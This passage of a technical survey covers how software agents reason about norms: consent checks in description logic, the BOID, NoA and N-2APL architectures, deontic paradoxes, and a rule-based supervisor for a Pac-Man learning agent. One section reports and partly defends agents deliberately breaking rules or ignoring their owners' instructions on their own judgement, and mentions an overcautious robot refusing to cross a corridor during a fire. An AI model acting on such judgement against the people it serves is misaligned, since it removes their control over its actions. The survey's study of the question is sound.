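The adverts meet the consent's conditions on data and storage, but nothing in the ontology makes advertising a kind of care. The reasoner therefore cannot prove that every advert falls within the consent, and the check fails. The company's whole policy is the union Alerts ⊔ Adverts, which falls within the consent only if both classes do. The company has to drop the adverts or ask Ana for a separate consent.

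KAoS used the same kind of test to decide whether a step in a rescue plan fell within the permitted actions. Unlike the ODRL comparison, this test doesn't require specific terms to be connected with general ones first, because an OWL reasoner works with the class hierarchy directly.

As in KAoS, an existential restriction allows other values, so an operation that both alerts a nurse and advertises a product would belong to Consent. The ontology must therefore state that each operation has only one purpose. A company that uses the same data for two purposes then has to declare two operations, and the reasoner checks each separately.

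The check is harder to pass when the company's description omits a property, and easier when Ana's consent omits one. If the company leaves the storage period out of its description of the alerts, the class includes alerts whose data the company keeps for ten years, and the check fails. If Ana's consent leaves out the storage period, the formal consent covers any period. The person who designs the consent form therefore has to make sure that it asks about every property that matters.

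### Why a restricted language helps

A company with millions of customers may need to repeat this check whenever a customer changes their consent or the company changes its policy. The amount of computation required depends heavily on what the policy language can express.

A reasoner can easily compare two single descriptions by checking one property at a time. As with the ages in the ODRL example, the comparison is harder when a person gives consent in several parts. Suppose Ana first agrees to storage for up to 180 days and later adds a second consent for 181 to 365 days. The two consents together cover a company that keeps data for up to 365 days, but neither does alone. The reasoner can cut the company's range at 180 days and check each piece separately. With one numerical property, the number of pieces grows only in proportion to the number of cuts. If every operation had numerical limits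 on storage, distance, age and price, the pieces would multiply as they do in the ODRL comparison. A language can prevent this by limiting the number of numerical ranges in each description.

Classes can cause the same difficulty. Suppose the ontology states that every member of the hospital's staff is either a doctor or a nurse, and Ana consents separately to sharing her data with doctors and with nurses. Together, the two consents cover a policy of sharing with "staff", but neither does alone. If the language bars ontologies from dividing a class into such alternatives, the reasoner can test each part of the consent by itself, but authors can no longer express some true and useful facts.

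### What the comparison leaves out

Subsumption compares two descriptions, so a company can pass the check by describing itself inaccurately. If the heart monitor company sells data to an insurer but declares only its alerts, the reasoner will report that it complies. To detect the sale, someone has to check what the company's software does. They could record each operation and test whether it belongs to the declared class, or have an enforcer intercept operations, as KAoS does. Either method works only if it covers every operation.

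Another weakness is that much of the legal judgement goes into the ontology before the reasoner starts. A company could define "wellness offers" as a kind of care, and its adverts would then pass. Description logic cannot show that this definition is wrong. The GDPR also requires consent to be freely given and informed, but the formal check assumes that Ana's consent is valid. A lawyer or a court has to weigh the facts of her situation to decide whether she had a real choice and understood what she was agreeing to.

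Consent is also only one ground for processing data. Under some conditions a health authority may use a patient's data to contain an epidemic without the patient's consent, as the CDC did in the tuberculosis example in Kagal's paper on Rei+. A check against consent alone would count this as a violation. A policy author can add other grounds as further classes, so that an operation complies if it falls within any of them. But many legal grounds have exceptions, some of which have their own exceptions.

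### Exceptions within description logic

Francesconi and Governatori (2023) set out to show that exceptions can be represented within description logic. They do this using the complement of a class, meaning everything outside it. According to Robaldo and Pozzato, they also use subsumption in OWL 2 to find the individuals that comply with a norm, aiming to keep computational complexity under control.

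The GDPR's rule on health data can illustrate the technique. The law generally forbids processing such data. Explicit consent lifts the ban, except where EU or national law provides that the patient cannot lift it. Leaving aside the other grounds for processing, an author could write:

```
Lawful    ≡ HealthProcessing ⊓ ExplicitConsent ⊓ ¬ConsentBarred
Unlawful  ≡ HealthProcessing ⊓ (¬ExplicitConsent ⊔ ConsentBarred)
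```

The symbol ¬ stands for the complement. Processing is lawful if the patient has explicitly consented and no law bars that consent. It is unlawful if either condition fails. Both classes are defined in ordinary OWL, so an existing reasoner can sort cases into them and is guaranteed to finish.

If a hospital has Ana's explicit consent on file but no entry on whether a law bars it, the open-world reasoner reaches no conclusion, as with the robot's unrecorded approval. An auditor can look up the law, but a program that must immediately release or withhold a record needs a further rule for undecided cases.

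The author also has to know all the exceptions when writing the definitions. If parliament later adds another exception, adding it as a new fact won't work, because in OWL new facts never withdraw a conclusion. Someone has to rewrite the definitions of both Lawful and Unlawful. This is manageable for a single article of a regulation but becomes laborious when many statutes amend one another. T-NORM avoids this rewriting by keeping exceptions in separate rules.

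Robaldo and Pozzato report that Anim, Robaldo and Wyner criticise Francesconi and Governatori's approach because OWL does not support times and totals, which many data protection rules involve. For example, a system has to compare two dates to decide whether a company deleted someone's data within a month, and it has to count people to enforce a limit on how many may see a record.

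## BOID: agents that weigh obligations

A consent check can show that a company's plan would break data protection law, but the company still decides whether to go ahead. An autonomous agent may face a similar choice between its norms and its own goals. Rei listed the effects of meeting or neglecting an obligation, but left the agent to compare them. From about 2001, researchers in Amsterdam and Aberdeen designed agents with a set procedure for making such choices.

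Their designs build on the *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) model. An agent's beliefs are what it takes to be true, its desires are outcomes it would like, and its intentions are what it has committed itself to. In a program, these are stored data and don't imply feelings. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that beliefs and desires are not enough without intentions, which keep behaviour stable and save an agent with limited time from reconsidering everything it has already decided. For example, a hospital robot that intends to take linen to Ward 5 does not stop at every corner to consider recharging instead. A BDI program repeatedly takes in observations, updates the agent's beliefs, decides what to pursue and carries out the next step of a plan.

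The model has no separate place for obligations. A designer could enter them as desires, but the agent could not then treat what other people require of it differently from what it wants. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) gives obligations their own component. Following the computer scientist Frank Dignum, it argues for representing norms explicitly because autonomous agents can violate obligations, for example when a desire is stronger. Programmers seldom do this, which is easy to justify if a program already contains the ideal behaviour and should never depart from it.

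### Rules in order of priority

BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each component holds conditional rules, such as "if I attend the conference, I must not overspend". The program starts with a set of observations, which no rule can override, and adds to that set in three steps.

1. Find every rule whose condition is in the set and whose conclusion does not contradict the set.
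2. Apply the one with the highest priority and add its conclusion.
3. Repeat until no rule adds anything new.

Broersen and colleagues call the finished set an *extension*. It contains the agent's goals, and a planner then looks for actions that achieve them.

All the rules in one component rank above or below all the rules in another, so the order of the four letters describes the type of agent. Of the 24 possible orders, Broersen and colleagues keep the six that put beliefs first. An agent that applied its desires before its beliefs would be prone to wishful thinking. If it wanted a long holiday but believed it could not get time off work, it would conclude that it was going anyway.

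Of the six orders, three put obligations before desires, which makes the agent *social*, and three put desires before obligations, which makes it *selfish*. If existing intentions outrank both, the agent is also *stable*. A stable agent that intends to go to the cinema will go even if it then acquires an obligation to visit its mother, unless it reconsiders its intentions.

Conflicts can arise within any of the four components or between any combination of them, which gives fifteen types. Two obligations can conflict, as when an honest answer would be impolite. The paper's most elaborate example involves all four components.

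### Two agents at one conference

An agent intends to go to a conference and would like to stay in a good hotel. A secretary has already booked an expensive flight. The agent must not spend too much on the trip, so with that flight it can afford only a cheap hotel. Six rules describe the situation:

```
belief      always                             → expensiveFlight
belief      expensiveFlight and goodHotel      → overspent
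belief      expensiveFlight and not overspent  → not goodHotel
intention   always                             → conference
obligation  conference                         → not overspent
desire      always                             → goodHotel
```

The table shows what happens under two of the orders.

| Step | Social agent (BIOD) | Selfish agent (BIDO) |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The flight is expensive | The flight is expensive |
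| Intention | Attend the conference | Attend the conference |
| Next component | Obligation: do not overspend | Desire: stay in the good hotel |
| Beliefs again | So the hotel must be a cheap one | So the trip will cost too much |
| Last component | The desire contradicts the set and has no effect | The obligation contradicts the set and has no effect |

The agents have the same rules and differ only in the order of two letters, but one keeps to the budget and the other violates its obligation. The belief rules above correct those in the paper, which pair the expensive flight with the better hotel. As printed, the paper's rules would put both agents in the better hotel.

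An order can also have effects that its name does not suggest. Broersen and colleagues call the BODI agent "super-social" because it ranks obligations above both desires and intentions, yet with these six rules it overspends. The duty to limit spending applies only once the agent has adopted the goal of attending the conference, and intentions come last in this order. By then the agent has already chosen the good hotel and concluded that it will overspend, which blocks the obligation.

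A second version of BOID can avoid this result by building several extensions, from which a separate component selects one. If the designer ranks obligations above intentions and desires but leaves those two tied, the program tries both orders. Applying the desire first leads to overspending, while applying the intention first triggers the obligation in time and leads to the cheap hotel.

Comparing whole extensions also matters when breaking one rule would trigger another. In an example that Broersen and colleagues take from earlier work, Al owes one task to Bob and another to Chris, and he cannot do both. If he does not intend to do Bob's task, he must tell Bob. The task might be trivial, but failing to tell Bob would make Al look unreliable. A program that compared only the two tasks would leave out the duty to tell Bob, because that duty arises only if Al decides against Bob's task.

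Broersen and colleagues leave the choice between extensions to further research. They list six possible methods, including choosing at random and choosing the extension that has most in common with the others, and say that all have drawbacks. The order of the letters does not settle Al's case, because it ranks types of rule regardless of how much is at stake. For the same reason, a social agent gives up its strongest desire for the slightest obligation. In this sense BOID ranks obligations more than it weighs them. Broersen and colleagues mention attaching gains and losses to individual rules as an alternative.

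They wrote a prototype in Prolog and ran it on examples such as the conference trip. The prototype lets a designer try out types of agent on small sets of handwritten rules, but the paper reports no test in a changing environment. In *BOID*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) revised the architecture so that agents can anticipate future goals. Their version uses abductive reasoning, which Bandara and colleagues applied to conflicts between Ponder policies.

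### Marking plans that break norms

In BOID, an obligation that loses a conflict has no further effect on the agent's choice. The Aberdeen group wanted agents to track which norms each course of action would violate. *NoA* (Kollingbaum and Norman, 2003) presents an architecture in which obligations motivate an agent to act.

A NoA agent has a library of ready-made plans, each with a list of its effects. Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues, in *Norm Refinement*, count a plan as consistent with the agent's norms if it meets three conditions:

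- the plan itself is not forbidden;
- none of its effects is forbidden;
- none of its effects counteracts something the agent is obliged to achieve.

An obligation is *strongly consistent* if every plan that would fulfil it meets these conditions, *weakly consistent* if at least one does, and *inconsistent* if none does.

They illustrate the last case with a research laboratory that has agreed to analyse a company's data. The contract forbids the laboratory to disclose the data or exceed its budget. Two online services can carry out the analysis. One is free but requires its users to publish their data, and the other keeps data private but costs more than the budget. Using either service would break the contract.

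*Informed Deliberation during Norm-Governed Practical Reasoning* (2006) explains that a NoA agent labels each problematic plan with cross-references to the norms concerned. The agent can then follow its norms or violate them. If it discarded every forbidden plan instead, it would have nothing left to do. Kollingbaum and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee an agent a conflict-free set of norms, even in simple scenarios, so agents need a way to continue when norms conflict.

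The labels can also help people repair the contract. Kollingbaum and colleagues show how with a toy world of two blocks, each of which an agent can move from either of two places to either of two others. That makes eight possible moves. A prohibition on moving block A rules out four of them. An obligation to move block A from place R allows a choice of two moves, both forbidden, so it is inconsistent. The parties have three ways to change this:

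- **Narrow the prohibition.** If it covers only moves of block A from the other place, both moves become available and the obligation is strongly consistent.
- **Broaden the obligation.** If moving any block from anywhere will do, four of the eight moves are allowed and the obligation is weakly consistent.
- **Add a permission that overrides the prohibition.** Permitting one of the two forbidden moves makes the obligation weakly consistent, and permitting both makes it strongly consistent.

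In the laboratory's case, the company could remove the conflict by lifting the ban on disclosure or increasing the budget. The method identifies these options, but the company still has to judge whether its secrets are worth more than the fee.

NoA's consistency test does not measure how serious a violation would be, so a plan that publishes one patient's record fails just like a plan that publishes a thousand. Kollingbaum and Norman applied the architecture to automated business transaction scenarios, where trust depends on carrying out contracts correctly. The proposal for renegotiating contracts offers worked examples but no performance measurements.

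### Deadlines and sanctions

An agent that can identify a violation still needs a way to decide whether to commit it. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, base the decision on the sanction. Their programming language, N-2APL, extends the BDI language 2APL. A norm specifies a condition, the state an agent must bring about, a deadline and a sanction for failing. For example, once a conference assigns a paper to a reviewer, the reviewer must return a review before the organisers notify authors of their decisions, or be blacklisted.

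The programmer ranks the agent's goals and the sanctions it might incur in a single order of priority. An obligation takes its priority from its sanction, and the agent has no other reason to fulfil it. Following BOID, Alechina and colleagues call an agent social if it ranks all its obligations above its own goals and selfish if it does the reverse.

Suppose a reviewing agent has three plans at 9 a.m., each of which needs its full attention.

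| Plan | Priority | Time needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with a family emergency | High | 4 hours | 1 p.m. |
| Review for a major conference | Medium | 3 hours | 5 p.m. |
| Review for a small workshop | Low | 3 hours | 4 p.m. |

The scheduler considers the plans from the highest priority down and arranges those it accepts by deadline.

1. The emergency takes from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. and meets its deadline.
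2. The conference review fits between 1 p.m. and 4 p.m.
3. The workshop review has an earlier deadline, so it would have to come before the conference review. That would delay the conference review until 7 p.m., two hours late.

The agent therefore drops the workshop review and accepts the sanction. If the emergency took only an hour, all three plans would fit. Plans that need less attention can run alongside others, so the agent could eat a sandwich on a train while writing a review. The scheduler also drops any plan that violates a prohibition with a higher priority than the plan.

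A higher priority outweighs any number of lower ones. The agent would abandon ten workshop reviews to complete one for the major conference, even if abandoning the ten did more harm to its reputation. Alechina and colleagues accept this because no known method finds the best total value quickly in every case. Their scheduler's running time grows only with the square of the number of plans, but it may miss the best schedule. If three plans have equal priority, it might choose the first even though the agent could have completed the other two instead.

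Alechina and colleagues prove that scheduling would become too hard to do quickly if prohibitions had deadlines, so N-2APL handles only prohibitions that last indefinitely. A hospital robot could not schedule a delivery for when a ward's quarantine ends, because the language cannot represent the end of the ban. The scheduler also assumes that the time each plan needs is fixed and known in advance, which is unlikely to hold for a robot that has to wait for lifts.

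The paper proves these properties mathematically and reports no experiment, which was common in the field. Bennett's Imperial College London thesis, *Implementing Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Systems*, found very few norm-governed systems beyond theoretical examples.

### Emergencies, conflicts and bad rules

All three designs let an agent violate a norm on purpose. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that agents need this ability. In one of their examples, a robot guide dog receives an order to cross the road because the light is green, but it detects a car running the red light and moves the other way. In another, a driverless taxi exceeds the speed limit because its passenger has a medical emergency.

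To judge such cases, Slavkovik and colleagues use a test from the philosopher Bernard Gert, based on whether impartial and reasonable people would publicly allow the violation. A violation is strongly justified if all of them would allow it, weakly justified if only some would, and unjustified if none would. The guide dog's and the taxi's violations are strongly justified. Slavkovik and colleagues also cite Singh and Singh, who hold that an agent has a duty to break a norm when following it would damage the value the norm serves. The order to the guide dog, for example, is meant to get its owner safely across the road, but obeying it could kill her.

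Conflicts between norms are a further argument against regimenting all of them. The laboratory in the NoA example cannot deliver its analysis without violating some term of its contract, so if all its norms were regimented, its agent could not deliver the analysis.

The argument from bad rules is more controversial. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a social media platform that bans images of female nipples, even in videos that teach women to check themselves for breast cancer. Activists post such images openly and accept a ban from the platform to get the rule changed. If software made the rule unbreakable, this form of protest would disappear. Slavkovik and colleagues warn that making rules unbreakable is especially tempting in digital environments, where it is easier than in the physical world, and that it can violate people's basic rights.

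This is a good reason to let people break a platform's rules, but a weaker reason to build software agents that break them. Civil disobedience is persuasive partly because the protester accepts the personal consequences. An agent that objects to a rule could keep following it while reporting the problem to whoever maintains it, whereas the guide dog has to disobey immediately because a car is coming.

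### Judging the agent's reasons

A speed camera records the same event whether a taxi is speeding to help a sick passenger or to save time. An institution that wants to excuse the first case and fine the second has to examine the agent's reasons. Slavkovik and colleagues propose a procedure that detects a violation, classifies it and then chooses a response.

| Violation | The agent's attitude | Response |
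|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | Offers an excuse, such as not knowing the rule | Usually a milder response, and clearer information about the rule |
| Direct disobedience | Hopes to avoid notice or punishment | Sanction, and a review of the monitoring |
| Justified exception | Gives a reason why it should not be punished | Record the violation and waive or reduce the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Acts openly, explains its protest and accepts punishment | Sanction, and a record for those who can change the rule |
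| Trolling | Acts openly without a reason and wants punishment | Sanction, with no influence on reform of the rule |

The norm stays the same when the institution waives a sanction, so the records still show how often agents break it. If the institution later receives better evidence, it can reclassify the case but must record the change.

The procedure depends on checking what agents say about themselves. At a minimum, a justification must be relevant, agree with the agent's account of events and not conflict with reliable evidence. Missing evidence therefore counts in the agent's favour. A taxi that falsely reported a medical emergency could escape its fine if no sensor or witness contradicted it. An institution could prevent this by requiring positive proof, but it would then fine an honest taxi for saving a life if the taxi's sensor was faulty. The design also assumes a single institution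 that never makes mistakes, and Slavkovik and colleagues leave to future work how agents could contest its decisions. They did not build or test the system, arguing that a toy version in a narrow domain would teach them no more than conceptual analysis.

### Trusting an agent that can disobey

People who share a road or a hospital with autonomous agents need to know what those agents will do. An agent that can violate norms is harder to predict because its behaviour depends on priorities that other people cannot see. The conference example shows how much that behaviour can depend on the priority order of two components, and the super-social agent shows that it may surprise even the designer.

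A small change in a numerical weight can also change the result. Slavkovik and colleagues apply a model of reasons to a user who is deciding whether to post a banned image in protest. Each reason has one weight for how strongly it supports an option and another for how strongly it counts against the alternative. The reasons against obeying the ban, which include public health and the chance of reform, total 5. The reasons for obeying, such as keeping the account, total 4, so under the model the user must protest. If keeping the account weighed one point more, the totals would be equal, and protest would be acceptable but not required. The numbers are invented for illustration, and someone would have to choose real ones for every situation the agent might meet.

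Like Tummala and Inclezan's penalty points, N-2APL depends on well-chosen sanctions. If the fine for missing a blood delivery is trivial, a robot will neglect the delivery for any goal ranked slightly higher. Raising every sanction does not solve the problem. Slavkovik and colleagues point out that executing people for walking on the grass would disrupt the society the rule is meant to help. An overcautious robot could do similar harm by refusing to cross a forbidden corridor during a fire.

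The threat of a sanction also does not deter some agents. In another of Slavkovik and colleagues' examples, a driverless car always exceeds the speed limit because its rich owner wants to show everyone that fines do not matter. In a third, a household robot ignores a request for another beer and goes to recharge because its owner may be too drunk to notice. That violation is harmless, but a medical robot that ignored an instruction because an inattentive nurse might not notice would be dangerous.

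These objections are strongest when a wrong decision to disobey would cause serious, irreversible harm. They are weaker against the guide dog, because refusing to move into traffic keeps it safe and its reason is easy to check afterwards. The emergency taxi is harder because speeding endangers other people. But a designer can foresee that taxis will sometimes carry sick passengers, so the speed limit could include an exception for them, with conditions that engineers test before the taxi goes on the road. The taxi would then not need to break the rule.

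## Rules with exceptions for game-playing agents and vehicles

A speed limit with an exception for medical emergencies can be stated in one sentence of English, but it is hard to handle in both standard deontic logic and description logic. The same is true of a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, which applies because someone has violated another duty. For example, a library might require readers to return a book by Friday and to pay a fine if they don't. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) discusses such duties in EU law, including one that falls on someone other than the party at fault. Article 36(4) of the Act requires the authority responsible for an organisation that assesses AI systems to investigate without delay if the authority has sufficient reason to think that the organisation no longer meets the Act's requirements.

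### Chisholm's four sentences

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the best-known puzzle about contrary-to-duty obligations in 1963. It consists of four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming". Lines 1 to 4 below are the most natural translation into standard deontic logic, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox*. The other lines derive a contradiction from them.

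```
1.  O(g)
2.  O(g → t)
3.  ¬g → O(¬t)
4.  ¬g
5.  O(t)        from 1 and 2, by the first axiom
6.  O(¬t)       from 3 and 4
7.  ¬O(¬t)      from 5, by the second axiom
```

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so the logic treats an ordinary moral situation as impossible.

Small repairs do not help much. Changing line 2 to g → O(t) blocks line 5, but in propositional logic a conditional with a false antecedent is always true. Since Jones does not go, the new line 2 follows from line 4 and adds nothing. The same reasoning makes it true that if Jones goes, he ought to burn down his neighbours' house. Changing line 3 to O(¬g → ¬t) similarly makes it follow from line 1.

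Another option is to drop the second axiom, which rules out conflicting obligations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why this fails, using the example of a person who promises to meet a friend on Friday and, if she breaks the promise, ought to apologise on Saturday. Without the axiom, a single conflict still makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. The logic also implies that she ought to keep her promise *and* apologise for not keeping it, a result philosophers call the pragmatic oddity.

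José Carmo and Andrew Jones removed the contradiction by separating ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally, the person ought to keep her promise and not apologise, but once she has decided to break it, she actually ought to apologise. However, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear which type of obligation should guide her. An autonomous agent would need to know this. *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts* (2014) argues that the paradox has no single solution because it combines several problems, including how to formalise conditional duties and how the meaning of "ought" depends on context.

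### Why an exception cannot cancel a prohibition

Exceptions cause a separate problem. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a traffic rule that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe.

Standard deontic logic, like description logic, is *monotonic*, meaning that new facts never remove a conclusion. Suppose a program derives from a red light that the car must not proceed. The prohibition remains even after the program receives the facts that the car is turning right and the road is clear. If the program also has a rule permitting safe right turns, it derives both a prohibition and a permission, which contradict each other.

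The rule's author can avoid the contradiction by writing the exception into the prohibition, as Francesconi and Governatori did for data protection law, but then has to rewrite the prohibition for every new exception. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) concludes that reasoning about norms requires a *non-monotonic* logic, since a new norm can override an earlier one.

### Defeasible deontic logic

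Guido Governatori and others developed *defeasible deontic logic* for rules of this type. Kaewsawee (2026), in *PolicyKG*, calls it the established response to exceptions, waivers and contrary-to-duty obligations. It has three kinds of rule:

- A *strict rule* (→) has no exceptions.
- A *defeasible rule* (⇒) holds unless there is evidence to the contrary.
- A *defeater* (⇝) can block the conclusion of a defeasible rule but cannot establish a conclusion of its own. Authors use defeaters for permissions that act as exceptions.

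A *superiority relation* settles conflicts by ranking one rule above another, as authors can do in Rei. The red-light rule needs four rules, based on Neufeld's example:

```
r1   red                       ⇒  must not proceed
r2   red, turningRight, safe   ⇝  may proceed
r3   (always)                  ⇒  safe
r4   objectWithin1m            →  not safe
```

To prove a conclusion, a program must find a strict or defeasible rule that supports it and whose conditions hold. It then has to answer every rule on the other side, either by showing that the opposing rule's conditions fail or by finding a stronger rule that supports the conclusion. The verdict changes as the program learns more:

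| What the program knows | Reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The light is red | r1 applies and r2 does not | Forbidden |
| The car is also turning right | r3 makes the turn safe, so r2 blocks r1 | Permitted |
| There is also an object within a metre | r4 overrides r3, so r2 no longer applies | Forbidden |

The rules also assume that turning right counts as proceeding. A full encoding would state this as a constitutive norm, because otherwise a program would not recognise r2 as an exception to r1.

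Suppose the author adds r5, under which the car must proceed if a police officer waves it through. Rules r1 and r5 support opposite conclusions. The logic is *sceptical*, so it proves neither conclusion without a ranking. If the author ranks r5 above r1, the car must proceed.

This small set of rules contains two mistakes. When the officer waves, the car must proceed even if an object is within a metre, because r4 affects only the exception for right turns. Rule r3 is also risky because it treats every turn as safe until a sensor reports an object, even if the sensor is broken.

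Chisholm's sentences cause no contradiction in this logic:

```
c1   (always)       ⇒  must go
c2   goes           ⇒  must tell
c3   does not go    ⇒  must not tell
```

Jones does not go, so c2 has no effect. He violates his duty to go, and he has a duty not to tell his neighbours he is coming. Rule c2 is not redundant either, because a rule whose condition fails just does not apply, whereas a conditional in propositional logic is true when its antecedent is false. But if the author takes the second sentence to apply whenever Jones *ought* to go, c2 and c3 conflict, and the author has to rank c3 higher.

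The logic also has an operator for *compensating obligations*, written ⊗. The library's rule becomes `returnByFriday ⊗ payFine`. The reader must return the book by Friday, and if she does not, she must pay the fine. Paying compensates for the violation, but the program can still record that it occurred.

A program can compute every conclusion in time proportional to the size of the rule set, so the logic is practical for agents that have to decide quickly. One alternative is answer set programming, a relative of Prolog. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) uses it to resolve Chisholm's paradox and several others. In one of its examples, the borrower of an electric car must return it before noon with enough charge. Later events, such as an accident that wrecks the car or an illness that delays the borrower, can override these duties.

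### A supervisor for Pac-Man

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent receives points for what it does and gradually learns which action in each situation earns the most over time. Researchers call the resulting strategy a "policy", although it contains no written rules.

A designer can train an agent to follow norms by subtracting points for violations, but this does not guarantee compliance, and the trained agent cannot explain why an action complies. Changing a norm also means retraining the agent. To avoid these problems, *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, leaves the trained agent unchanged and adds a separate program that checks the agent's options before each action.

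They tested this supervisor in 2021 on the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze, eating 97 food pellets for 10 points each and losing a point at every step. It gains 500 points for finishing the food and loses 500 if one of two ghosts catches it. After eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The researchers prohibited eating ghosts and called the new version "vegan" Pac-Man.

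The agent has data only on where everything is, whether the ghosts are edible and which of five actions (four directions and stopping) are available. The supervisor has to connect these facts to the idea of eating a ghost.

1. The agent reports its situation. For example, Pac-Man is at (2,3), an edible ghost is at (2,4), and Pac-Man can go north, go south or stop.
2. The supervisor turns this report into facts and adds constitutive rules. Moving north towards a nearby edible ghost counts as eating it, because Pac-Man might do so.
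3. A theorem prover called SPINdle applies defeasible deontic logic and concludes that moving north is forbidden.
4. The supervisor removes that move, and the agent chooses the remaining action that its training rates highest.

In 2021, the researchers tested an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts, running 100 games with the supervisor and 100 without it. Without the supervisor, the agent averaged 1.7 ghosts eaten and 1,504 points per game, and won 87% of its games. With the supervisor, it ate no ghosts, averaged 1,212 points and won 92%.

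Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, repeated the test with more training and 1,000 games per condition. They also tried other norms:

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
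| Eat no ghosts and avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

Under the vegan norm, the agent won about as often as before. Most of the points it lost were those it would have gained by eating ghosts. SPINdle took about a millisecond on average to reach its conclusions, but the rule set was small, rarely more than 50 rules.

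The supervisor did not clearly enforce this one norm better than training did. Neufeld and colleagues compare their results with those of Noothigattu and others, who trained Pac-Man not to eat ghosts. Over 100 games, that agent ate an average of 0.03 ghosts and scored 1,269. With the supervisor, however, someone can change the norms without retraining the agent, and the program can show which rule excluded an action.

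### When every action breaks a rule

Pac-Man still ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 vegan games, nearly always because it was trapped in a corridor between two edible ghosts. Even stopping was forbidden, because a ghost might move into Pac-Man.

In these cases, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. It supposes that each action in turn is obligatory and calculates a score:

```
score = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated
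```

The supervisor recommends the action with the highest score, and if several tie, the agent chooses among them. Neufeld and colleagues took inspiration from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicts among commands in the sacred Vedas. He favoured following the command that conflicts with the fewest others.

Counting violated rules is a crude measure of harm, because a trivial rule counts as much as a vital one and splitting a norm into two rules could double its influence. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilds the supervisor in answer set programming. A weak constraint is a condition that a program should meet if possible, with a penalty if it does not, so whoever writes the norms can give serious violations a higher penalty.

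A contrary-to-duty obligation can also guide the choice. Neufeld and colleagues added a rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. The rule resembles James Forrester's well-known puzzle, in which Smith ought not to murder Jones but, if he does, ought to murder him gently. The researchers applied the rule to a situation from an earlier game, in which Pac-Man had one ghost to the east and another around a corner to the northwest. Moving east or west would now break two rules, while stopping would break only one, so the supervisor recommended stopping.

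Records of violations helped the researchers find gaps in the norms. In one 2021 game, Pac-Man and a blue ghost entered a power pellet's square at the same moment. The ghost was not yet edible when the supervisor checked the move, so no rule forbade the move, but Pac-Man ate the ghost. The researchers then added a rule to keep Pac-Man away from power pellets when a ghost was near.

Avoiding danger can make the agent lose, as the last two rows of the table show. Pac-Man could not win if it avoided the areas around the power pellets, because those areas also contained food. Avoiding only the power pellets should have left the game winnable, but the agent had learned its strategy without that rule. When the supervisor removed its highest-ranked move, its next-ranked move was sometimes to stop, and it could remain stuck until a ghost caught it.

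An exception that permits an action only after a violation can also reward the violation. In one version, Pac-Man could eat ghosts freely once it had violated the ban. It violated the ban in 55 of 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues explain that the permission gave the agent more points for eating ghosts, which affected its learning and led it into more situations where it could not avoid eating one.

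### Bringing norms into training

These problems arise because the agent learns without knowing the norms. Neufeld's 2022 paper uses the supervisor during training instead. The agent receives a punishment whenever it takes an action that SPINdle can prove is forbidden.

The agent keeps two estimates for each action, one of future points and one of future punishments. Neufeld tried combining them in a weighted sum and, separately, considering punishments first and points second. Both methods produced the same best strategy, and the size of the punishment did not matter. The norms for this test required Pac-Man to be "benevolent" and defined what that involved. The agent learned to behave as it had under the direct ban on eating ghosts.

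Training loses some of the supervisor's advantages. The agent has to learn again when the norms change, and punishing an action, unlike removing it, does not prevent it. A yes-or-no punishment also does not indicate which of several forbidden actions is worst. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) adds a technique for counting violations, which lets agents learn from a wider range of norms.

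Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, adapt a method from research on safe learning. Their agents minimise penalties for violations instead of maximising rewards for compliance. This matters for contrary-to-duty obligations, such as the duty to apologise for breaking a promise, because an agent rewarded for apologising would have a reason to break promises. With penalties alone, the agent does best to keep its promises. In case studies, the method handled contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and obligations with time limits.

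An agent could also avoid traps by looking further ahead. Neufeld and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the supervisor needed a way to plan around future violations. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) applies legal reasoning to planning with a world model, which predicts the results of actions before an agent takes them.

### Queensland's overtaking rules

Unlike Pac-Man's world, which contains a few precisely defined objects, traffic law relies on drivers' judgement. In *Traffic Rules Encoding Using Defeasible Deontic Logic*, Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues used that logic to assess automated vehicles against rules that the Australian state of Queensland wrote for human drivers.

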